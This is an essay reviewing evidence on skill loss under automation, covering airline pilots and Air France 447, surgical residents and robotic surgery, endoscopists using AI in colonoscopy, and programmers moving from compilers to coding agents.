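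All 16 pilots had practised raw-data flying extensively in their early training, but only two still did so even occasionally. Their hand control held up fairly well. On the arrival, pilots flying on raw data left their course in 1 of 48 cases and missed their altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 48, compared with 0 and 1 on autopilot. They had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

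The pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons on the ground. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one reached it. Four then failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally handles.

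The researchers also created three instrument failures after secretly disabling the warnings that would have announced them.

| Failure | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% left their altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% left their heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to stalling | 94% |

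Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed failure, half of them triggered the stall warning at least four times before resolving the problem. Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in their airline's regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

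Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But some people may be less attentive in general, and so both daydream more and make more mistakes. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

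The pilots were volunteers and had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so the experiment cannot measure how much they had forgotten. For evidence of forgetting, Casner and colleagues rely partly on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills survived well, but recall of procedures and awareness of position deteriorated significantly. The 1971 experiment measured forgetting directly, but after a complete break rather than years of flying with automation.

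Most crews may no longer need to know how to navigate by radio beacon, much as people no longer need to centre a heading by counting letters. But pilots still need to know where the aircraft is and to spot a false reading, because without these abilities they can't monitor the computer.

### Other tests of manual flying

Other studies are less reassuring about hand control. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a raw-data approach, measuring how far they strayed from the radio beams that lead to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better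 than total flying experience did.

These results can be reconciled with Casner's, which included only errors large enough to matter in operation. A pilot can drift further from the beam than before without crossing that threshold. Manual control probably does fade without practice, but the lost precision may seldom matter on a routine approach.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared eight pilots who were still flying with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight management system work together seemed to fade more than knowledge of standard flight profiles. Pilots' ability to gather and combine information also seemed more vulnerable than their ability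 to plan. But half the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, the circuit an aircraft flies while it waits, and this was unrelated to time away, so some of these gaps may not be due to forgetting. With four pilots per group on each aircraft type, the study can suggest which skills are at risk but not how fast they fade.

More recent evidence comes mainly from airlines' own accounts. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, also described data from one airline where 25 to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. "Crisis" is too strong a word for these findings, since there are no earlier figures for comparison and most of the landings were apparently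 acceptable.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report.

The captain was resting and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet when the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to control the nose angle and engine power while identifying the fault.

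Instead, the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague said "we've lost the speeds" and told him several times to descend, but neither called for the procedure. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot applied full power and kept pulling the nose up, and neither pilot mentioned a stall.

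When the captain returned about 50 seconds later, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The measured airspeed had become so low that the computers rejected the readings used for the stall warning, and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, although in the initial failure no speed display had given false readings for much more than a minute.

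The BEA attributes the crash to a combination of causes. The copilots had never trained at high altitude in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They received no message that the measured speeds disagreed, and the flight director sometimes signalled them to raise the nose. Surprise disrupted their teamwork. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing problem, and Air France had modified the first of its aircraft two days before the crash. Crews in previous incidents had also doubted the stall warning. It is therefore impossible to say how much the crew would have benefited from more manual practice, and one crash cannot show that pilots in general were getting worse.

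*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as a case of skill degradation and quotes the BEA on the missing high-altitude training. But the missing training suggests that the copilots had never acquired the skill. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. One of them had flown 6,547 hours, evidently without gaining the missing experience.

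### Pilots who begin with automation

The pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of about 4,800 hours without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines or flying schools reduce early training in hand flying or reading raw instruments. The experiment shows what experts retain after years of automation, but it provides little evidence about people who start with it.

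Pilots have worried about these newcomers for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites a senior pilot's phrase for younger colleagues who relied on the computer-drawn route on their displays, "children of the magenta line". In the survey that Halldale reports, an airline manager observed that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones do, and asked how they would ever gain the experience. This is one manager's impression, not a test of young pilots, but inexperience could plausibly keep them from the practice they need. A new copilot has more to learn from hand-flying an approach on a clear day than a rusty captain does, but also more reason to leave the autopilot on, because the captain already knows what a good approach feels like.

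### Rules on practice, and their limits

After the Air France crash, BEA asked European regulators to require regular exercises in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. American rules require airlines to train pilots in manual flight, according to a working paper for ICAO, the UN aviation agency. But practice on ordinary passenger flights is still largely up to the airline. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a non-binding bulletin from the European regulator, encourages such practice "when feasible" and lists conditions to consider first, such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. EASA is more cautious than the FAA, whose 2022 guidance suggests extensive manual flying in normal operations. European airlines' policies range from using full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever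 possible below a certain altitude.

Hand-flying with passengers on board carries a risk, since a tired crew in busy airspace may fly less accurately than the autopilot. Airlines also record flight data to detect deviations, and this monitoring can discourage the manual practice that other safety guidance recommends. Respondents in Halldale's survey said that pilots avoided manual flying for fear of appearing in those records.

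Simulators let pilots train for emergencies without the danger, but also without much of the surprise. Airline pilots use them for regular training and checks, and the captain of Air France 447 had completed one of each less than six weeks before the crash. BEA notes that simulator exercises follow a set scenario and that crews more or less know which failures to expect. A pilot can therefore pass by carrying out the right procedure without having to work out which one applies.

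### Fifteen hundred hours or a better course

The United States also regulates how much experience a pilot needs before joining an airline. In 2009 a regional airliner, Colgan Air 3407, crashed near Buffalo, New York. Investigators found that inadequate training had contributed, according to *Strong Pilot Training Standards Keep Our Skies Safe* by ALPA, the largest American pilots' union. Congress passed a law in 2010 raising the requirements. Since 2013 a first officer, or copilot, has generally needed to be at least 23 and have at least 1,500 flying hours, although a restricted certificate is available from 21 with fewer hours (AviTrader, 2013). Regional airlines had previously hired pilots with as few as 250 hours (ALPA, 2026).

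A copilot with 250 hours was in effect an apprentice, doing useful work beside an experienced captain. The union's president, Jason Ambrosi, objects to this, saying the public does not deserve "on-the-job training in an airliner". The rule moved much of the learning to before the first airline job, often at the beginner's expense. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) cites an estimate by the Regional Airline Association, which represents the employers, that qualifying now costs more than $80,000 to $100,000.

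Regional airlines argue that a structured course teaches more than accumulating flight hours. An FAA advisory committee once proposed requiring 500 actual hours plus credit for academic training, according to AVweb's *Committee Challenges New 1500 Hr Requirement For FO's*. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify with fewer hours, comparing its programme to military training. Opponents replied that the armed forces select and train pilots much more rigorously, according to Flying magazine. The FAA refused the request, calling it "overly simplistic" to think the change would solve a perceived pilot shortage, according to Fortune (2022). Both sides had money at stake, because a lower requirement gives airlines more applicants and a higher one strengthens the bargaining position of pilots who already qualify.

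The evidence supports neither side very well. The union credits the rule with the good safety record since 2010, but some experts doubt that the rule alone explains it, according to *Flying*. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. *Flying the Needles* found that recent practice matters more than total experience, which also counts against using total hours to measure skill, though it studied hand control among working airline pilots, not judgement among beginners. On the other side, Casner's pilots gained no visible benefit from practising odd instrument readings in training, and BEA found that simulator sessions had not prepared the Air France crew. A second working paper for ICAO argues that guidance on competency-based training, which assesses what pilots can do instead of counting hours, is not yet mature enough for regulators to rely on.

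How pilots spend those hours probably matters more than the number. Someone who spends 1,000 hours teaching beginners in a small aircraft practises hand flying and catching other people's mistakes, but learns little about an airliner's computers at 35,000 feet. A simulator course can cover the computers and repeat rare failures, but only failures its designers have thought of. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to set requirements for an enhanced training programme with a national curriculum, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

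### Fewer accidents with weaker skills

Lefrancois, Matton and colleagues note in *The role of Pilots' monitoring strategies in flight performance* that aircraft accidents have declined for decades, partly because of automation. EASA likewise credits automation with a substantial improvement in safety. Better engines, navigation equipment and training also contributed. Still, anyone who wants pilots to return to routine hand flying has to explain why the accident record improved as pilots did less of it.

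Flying can become safer even as pilots' manual skills weaken. In a hypothetical example, crews without automation face 100 dangerous situations per million flights and mishandle 1% of them, causing one accident. If automation reduces the dangerous situations to 10 but lack of practice doubles the share that crews mishandle, the accident rate falls to 0.2 per million flights. A falling accident rate can therefore justify automation without showing that pilots have kept their skills.

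Extra practice could then make flying even safer, as long as practising on passenger flights does not cause more accidents than it prevents. The accident record is weak evidence about newcomers because many captains in those decades had learned to fly with much less automation. Bainbridge made the same point about automated plants.

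## Surgical trainees and endoscopists working with machines

Pilots lose practice because the autopilot does the flying. In robotic surgery, the surgeon still makes every cut, but trainees lost most of their practice because the surgeon no longer needed their help. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that after experienced doctors began using AI with some patients, they found precancerous growths less often in patients they examined without it.

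### From four hands to two

In open surgery, a resident (the American term for a doctor training in a specialty) and a senior surgeon work on the same patient, one holding tissue back while the other cuts. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) that most of this work required "four hands and two people". The surgeon needed the resident's help and so could hardly avoid this apprenticeship, in which the resident moved from easy steps to hard ones under supervision.

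The da Vinci robot has four arms that hold thin instruments inside the patient. The surgeon moves the arms with hand controls at a console about 15 feet away. The robot makes no decisions, but it lets one person do nearly all the work that used to take two.

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years comparing open and robotic operations at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 leading teaching hospitals. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior resident, Kristen, in two prostate operations six months apart. In the open operation, she led much of the delicate cutting under supervision, closed the patient and let a junior resident put in the last stitches. In the robotic one, she was unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes out of four hours. In Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), Beane estimated that residents at his five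 hospitals spent ten to twenty times less time operating in robotic surgery than in open surgery.

The senior surgeons had good reasons to limit residents' time at the console. Beane watched an expert remove possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, a resident struggle for forty minutes to do the same. In open surgery a slow resident is still a useful assistant, but a resident's turn at the console only makes the operation longer.

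Residents also got worse practice. In *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, Beane (2018) describes "helicopter" teaching, in which surgeons constantly corrected residents in front of the team and repeatedly took back the controls. In open surgery, a resident who loses the lead keeps working as the assistant, but a resident who lost the robot's controls had nothing left to do. One compared it to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". The rest of the time, residents stood at the bedside suctioning smoke and fluid from the patient, or watched on a screen.

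Beane's estimate comes mostly from urology and a single make of robot, so it may not hold for every kind of surgery. Other figures show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Green, a surgical researcher in San Francisco, cites a study in which residents took part in all the keyhole operations and 70% of the robotic ones, but sat at the robot's console only 21% of the time.

### How a minority became competent

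Beane thinks that roughly one in five residents at top institutions learn robotic surgery successfully, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. He calls their methods "shadow learning" because the methods broke the norms of surgical training and nobody discussed them openly.

Some of these residents specialised early, concentrating on robotic surgery while still in medical school and giving up part of their general training. Others practised for long hours on simulators and studied recordings of operations on YouTube, although their profession prized learning in the operating room. A few made their own annotated recordings and learned a good deal from labelling each phase of the operation, each technique and each kind of failure.

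Many also found ways to operate with little supervision. Urology had used robots the longest, and its residents sometimes rotated into departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well. Those surgeons let the residents operate because they assumed the residents had learned from real experts and because they were less likely to notice flaws in the residents' work. Sometimes they even asked the residents for advice. This gave the residents effective practice, but it also meant that learners were operating on patients under supervisors who might miss their mistakes.

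This also harmed other residents. Once a senior surgeon saw that a resident could handle the robot, that resident got more time at the console, which left less for the others, so a small early lead tended to grow. The residents who fell behind still finished with full legal authority to perform robotic operations. Those who succeeded had often become too specialised, since most were heading for jobs that required general surgical skills. Hospitals had also added robotic surgery to the curriculum without making enough time for it, and Beane found that residents often mastered neither open nor robotic surgery.

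We can't tell from the fieldwork how much the methods themselves contributed, because a resident who hunts for chances to operate is probably more determined than average and might have learned faster under any system. The one-in-five figure is also Beane's own estimate, not an exam pass rate. Neither limitation changes the finding that residents lost practice.

### Second consoles and simulators

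Intuitive Surgical, the robot's maker, introduced a second console that lets the senior surgeon hand over the instruments and take them back without leaving the seat, like the dual controls in a driving instructor's car. Beane reported in 2015 that the second console had not notably increased residents' operating time at the hospitals he studied.

Later results are more encouraging. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies of the system. One compared 77 robotic hysterectomies done with one console and 49 done with two. Fellows, who are surgeons in further training after residency, did part of the work in each operation. They operated for a median of 39 minutes with one console and 54 minutes with two, and performed more of the steps when there were two. Control also changed hands more often with two consoles,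 so the second console may have brought more interruptions as well as more practice. Complications occurred in four of the one-console operations and five of the two-console operations, too few to tell whether the risk differed.

In a study of 381 prostate operations from the same review, final-year residents performed more than half of each operation. Operations averaged 171 minutes with two consoles and 222 with one. The researchers compared past records, so other changes at the hospital may explain some of the time saved. An Australian programme divided the prostate operation into 13 steps and let trainees take on more of them as they improved. This deliberately recreated the progression from easy to hard work that open surgery had provided without planning. Trainees completed over three-quarters of the steps in 31% of cases.

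A second console doesn't seem to make teaching more effective. In the review's only randomised trial, 40 medical students learned to tie surgical knots with one console or two, and the two groups finished equally fast. Whether the surgeon hands over the controls in a real operation probably matters more.

Many residents still get little or no time at the console. *Need for formalized robotic training and curriculum in obstetrics and gynecology residency* reports a survey of 75 American residents, 93% of whom could sit at the console. But 60% had never completed at least half of a robotic operation. Some were presumably early in their training and would get the chance later. Residents' own reports may also overstate the problem. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) compared residents' estimates with the console time that Intuitive calculated,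 and found that residents had done more than they thought.

Simulators let trainees repeat a movement as often as they like without risk to a patient. In 2015 Beane found that most hospitals set aside too little time for simulator practice, so residents practised when they would otherwise have slept or seen their families. He contrasted this with aviation, which had provided for practice outside live work. According to *Robotic versus Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, robotic training courses for residents all came to include simulation, but their content varied widely and nobody had formally evaluated them.

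### Nineteen experts in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems analyse the camera's picture as the doctor works and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

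Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so the doctors could not choose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

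Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

If this was a loss of skill, it came very quickly. The doctors also kept practising without AI, averaging about 34 unassisted examinations each in the second period, compared with 42 in the first. Pilots who never fly on raw data lose far more practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to relying on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was assisting. Habits of attention could change within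 weeks and might change back as quickly.

But the study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The adjustment covers age and sex but not unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

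The most puzzling result is that on AI days in the second period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors who take part in them get worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. The data fit equally well with the explanation that hurry or a different mix of patients lowered the rate on every day of the second period, with or without AI.

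The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it seems. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods, though with so few cases a modest change could have gone undetected.

### Replies and further trials

A comment in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the Polish result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, and suggested the change of season as another possible explanation for the Polish result.

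The most useful reply to the Polish findings is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first before they had AI, then with it, and then after the researchers had taken it away. Six of the doctors were experienced, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when they joined. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across, so the levels are not comparable with the Polish ones, but the changes are.

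| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' polyp detection rate barely changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI and seem to have kept some of the gain afterwards. However, the three who had found polyps least often at the start did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, most of this gain disappeared, and they found no sign of lasting harm or benefit in either group. But given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen by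 about five points.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked some days with AI and some without, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it by the last measurement. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed and that there was no established remedy for deskilling.

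Evidence from Japan also suggests that AI does not cause deskilling. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al (2026)* describes 53 doctors who used AI for some of their colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates did not change significantly. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so AI could have slowed their progress without reversing it.

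The same difficulty affects the Norwegian beginners. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and one might expect beginners to improve in that time. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to gain. To find out whether AI held them back, the researchers would have needed similar beginners who never used it.

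In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it, and reported that the AI-trained group later did better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

Doctors' unassisted skill matters to patients only when the AI is off. HMP Global Learning Network reports an American study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements in care may have contributed to the drop. Still, a hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unassisted skill for a gain of that size if the AI is reliably available.

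### The junior engineer's place in the operating room

Junior engineers are in a position closer to that of Beane's surgical residents than to that of the Polish doctors. The robot removed the residents' part in the work without automating the surgery. A coding agent that is far from replacing senior engineers can still do the same to juniors, if it lets a senior finish a small job faster alone than by handing it to a junior and correcting the result.

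The Polish study applies more directly to senior engineers, who learned to find faults before they had AI and now look for them with its help. Both problems may occur at once in software. A surgeon at the console still operates all day and keeps his skill, whereas a senior engineer who delegates to an agent writes less code.

The inexperienced Norwegians handled the camera themselves, examined the whole bowel and removed what they found, while the AI only marked places to check. Their work resembles that of a junior engineer who writes a change and then asks an AI to look for bugs in it. A junior who asks an agent to write the change gives up much more of the work, so for them the comparison is less apt and less comforting than it might seem.

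A resident kept from operating by the robot knows he is missing practice because he spends the operation watching, but a junior engineer who closes tickets with an agent may not notice. Unlike residents, though, juniors can put the agent aside and attempt the repair themselves, since a failed attempt on a test copy of the program harms nobody. This takes longer, and seniors have to tolerate delays similar to the resident's forty minutes on the lymph nodes, against the expert's ten.

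## Programmers after compilers and high-level languages

Most programmers stopped writing machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out, decades ago, and software did not collapse. Software engineers often cite this history in response to worries about AI coding. They argue that if a coding agent is just the next kind of compiler, junior engineers lose little by never learning to write code by hand. The argument is largely right about compilers, but it applies to agents only if engineers can trust an agent's output for the same reasons they trust a compiler's.

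### What a compiler does

A *compiler* translates a program from a language that people can read fairly easily into machine instructions. Suppose an online shop's program contains these two lines:

```
subtotal = price * quantity
total = subtotal + postage
```

The compiler gives each name a place in memory. It produces instructions to copy the price into a register (a small store inside the processor), multiply it by the quantity, add the postage, and copy the result to the place reserved for the total. It may rearrange these steps, and may never store the subtotal if nothing else uses it, but it must produce the same total because the language defines what the two lines mean. A programmer working in *assembly language* writes such instructions one at a time, with a short word for each, and keeps track of the registers.

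### Fortran and the priesthood

John Backus, who led the team that built Fortran at IBM, proposed the project in late 1953 to save money. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that a computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to half of the computer's time. If a centre spent equal amounts on programmers and the computer, and used half its computer time for debugging, 75% of its money went on writing and correcting programs (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5).

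Many programmers were hostile to early compilers and high-level languages. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, describes a "priesthood" that welcomed help with clerical drudgery but derided any plan to open programming to more people. Some even opposed using decimal numbers. When two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a compiler for algebraic formulas running in January 1954, other programmers ignored it. Backus was hardly neutral, but he also gives the sceptics' reasons. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten, and promoters had credited some of them with almost human understanding.

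Fortran's makers overpromised too. In 1954 they wrote that it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and that its programs would run about as fast as hand-written ones. They expected to finish within about six months but took until April 1957. *FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, their paper on the finished compiler, gives the more modest aim of cutting coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the work it had been, and reports that the team's experience had confirmed their expectations. Customers kept finding faults in the compiler until late summer 1957.

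The Fortran compiler did deliver the promised speed, and it rearranged calculations in ways that astonished its makers. In an April 1958 survey of 26 computer centres, more than half used Fortran for most of their problems. Those first users could still read machine code, so unlike most later programmers, they could judge the compiler's output themselves.

### Kraft's prediction

In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the sociologist Philip Kraft argued, much as Braverman had about factories, that managers were dividing and routinising programming so that they could hire cheaper people. His main example was "structured programming", which restricts programmers to a few ways of ordering a program's steps. Communications of the ACM's *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering* lists his other examples, including ready-made modules, strictly hierarchical teams, and locked computer rooms that only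 operators could enter. Kraft was astonished that programmers accepted all this so readily.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought programmers had little to resist. In *A book review* (1978), he objected that Kraft offered almost no evidence. He argued that machines had taken over the routine parts of programming, but the other parts remained, and people now wanted computers to do more ambitious things. He accepted that older programmers with little formal training might struggle to find work, but said this was because the job had become harder. Dijkstra was defending his own cause, as a leading advocate of structured programming, but later events supported him. As Communications of the ACM points out, software became more complex, managers never brought its maintenance under control, and the locked computer rooms disappeared.

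Compilers could have reduced the number of programming jobs. If a compiler cuts the labour in each program to a fifth, programmers keep their jobs only if customers want at least five times as many programs. Customers evidently wanted far more, and employers complained of a shortage of programmers in the early 1960s and again in the 1990s. Typists also became more productive, but their managers took over the typing. Fortran was likewise meant to let scientists and engineers write their own programs, yet demand for specialists grew.

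### Programmers who never learned assembly language

Many later programmers never learned much assembly language, if any. Nobody seems to have tested them for resulting weaknesses, as Casner tested pilots. But people who did not know assembly language wrote a great deal of working software, which suggests that ordinary programming did not require it.

Programmers rarely needed to check a compiler's output. A compiler follows a defined language, and the same version with the same settings should translate the same program the same way each time. Many people use the same compiler, and once its developers fix a fault that one user has found, everyone can get the fix.

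Compilers make mistakes, sometimes without warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool called Csmith that writes random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid program. One widely distributed version of the GCC compiler produced code that treated 1 as greater than 255.

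In a test with a million random programs, the rate of wrong translations ranged from 0.005% to 0.043% across 11 versions of the compiler GCC. For LLVM, another major compiler, it ranged from 0.0002% in the best version to 7.5% in the worst. Most parts of a different compiler, CompCert, had been mathematically proved correct, and the testers found errors only in the unproved parts. After CompCert's developers extended the proofs, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no wrong translations.

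Csmith's programs are deliberately strange, and ordinary software triggers these bugs much less often. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined how 45 known LLVM bugs affected 309 software packages with 10 million lines of code. The packages' own tests failed only three times. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) built 13 existing programs with faulty and repaired compilers, giving 552 combinations of program and bug. In 447 combinations, the two compilers produced identical output. In the other 105, the programs had the same code or gave the same results on every input tried. Both studies cover only known bugs.

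Some people still need the lower-level skill. Yang and colleagues warn that programmers who write operating-system kernels or software for embedded devices can run into compiler bugs quite often, because their code is unusual. Compiler developers need the skill too, and AI had not replaced them by mid-2026. In March, *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) reported that leading models properly fixed fewer than 21% of the bugs in the part of LLVM that optimises code. In July, *LLVM-Bench* (2026) still found AI techniques limited, though stronger models have appeared since. A few such specialists are enough, because each repair helps everyone who uses the compiler.

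### Where a coding agent differs

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026) calls a language model that turns a written description into code "the ultimate compiler front-end". The front end is the part of a compiler that reads the source program. But English has no definition that settles what a request means. For example, "Refund customers whose orders arrive damaged" leaves open whether to refund the postage. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites research that found ambiguity worth repairing in about 44% of the task descriptions in coding benchmarks. Programming languages have gaps too. The C standard leaves the results of 191 kinds of operation undefined, but it lists them, so a programmer can learn to avoid them.

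An agent's output also varies from run to run. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. Seven runs with the same model and settings produced programs that had 10 to 17 files and roughly 790 to 1,320 lines, and scored between 38 and 42 out of 42. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 runs in which results still varied at the setting meant to remove randomness.

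A programmer with a compiler can discard the machine code and regenerate it from the source whenever necessary. Any differences in the new machine code are harmless if it behaves the same way. But if a team reruns a request to an agent, it may get a program that behaves differently, so the team keeps the generated code and builds on it. Someone has to be able to repair that code because it is now the team's source.

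Repeating a request doesn't reliably expose a misunderstanding either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a task to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the task's tests expected the largest whole number. Such consistent misreadings affected more than 10% of tasks in one standard benchmark and 32% in another. When the researchers deliberately made the first benchmark's descriptions vague, the rate rose above 50%. Csmith, by contrast, could find errors by comparison because no two unrelated compilers ever gave the same wrong answer.

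Newer models have overtaken the ones in that study, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. A human programmer might also have chosen the "wrong" reading of the list, since the description didn't rule it out. But a better model cannot give a shop's custom code the many users that a compiler has. If an agent misreads one shop's refund policy, no other shop will run that code and report the fault first.

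### The best case for the analogy

Early compilers were unreliable too, and agents are improving quickly. In Mehta's runs, Claude Opus 4.6 packaged the application to run on another machine at the first attempt in 5 of 26 cases, and its successor did so in 18 of 24. Raising the newer model's reasoning effort setting increased the share of runs that needed no correction from 28% to 89%. The runs covered a single application and one person graded them, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but the improvement is large.

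Tests can also partly define what a program should do. If they specify the right answer for every case that matters, nobody needs to care how the code reaches it. But tests check only the cases someone thought of, and a shop may never test what happens when a customer requests the same refund twice.

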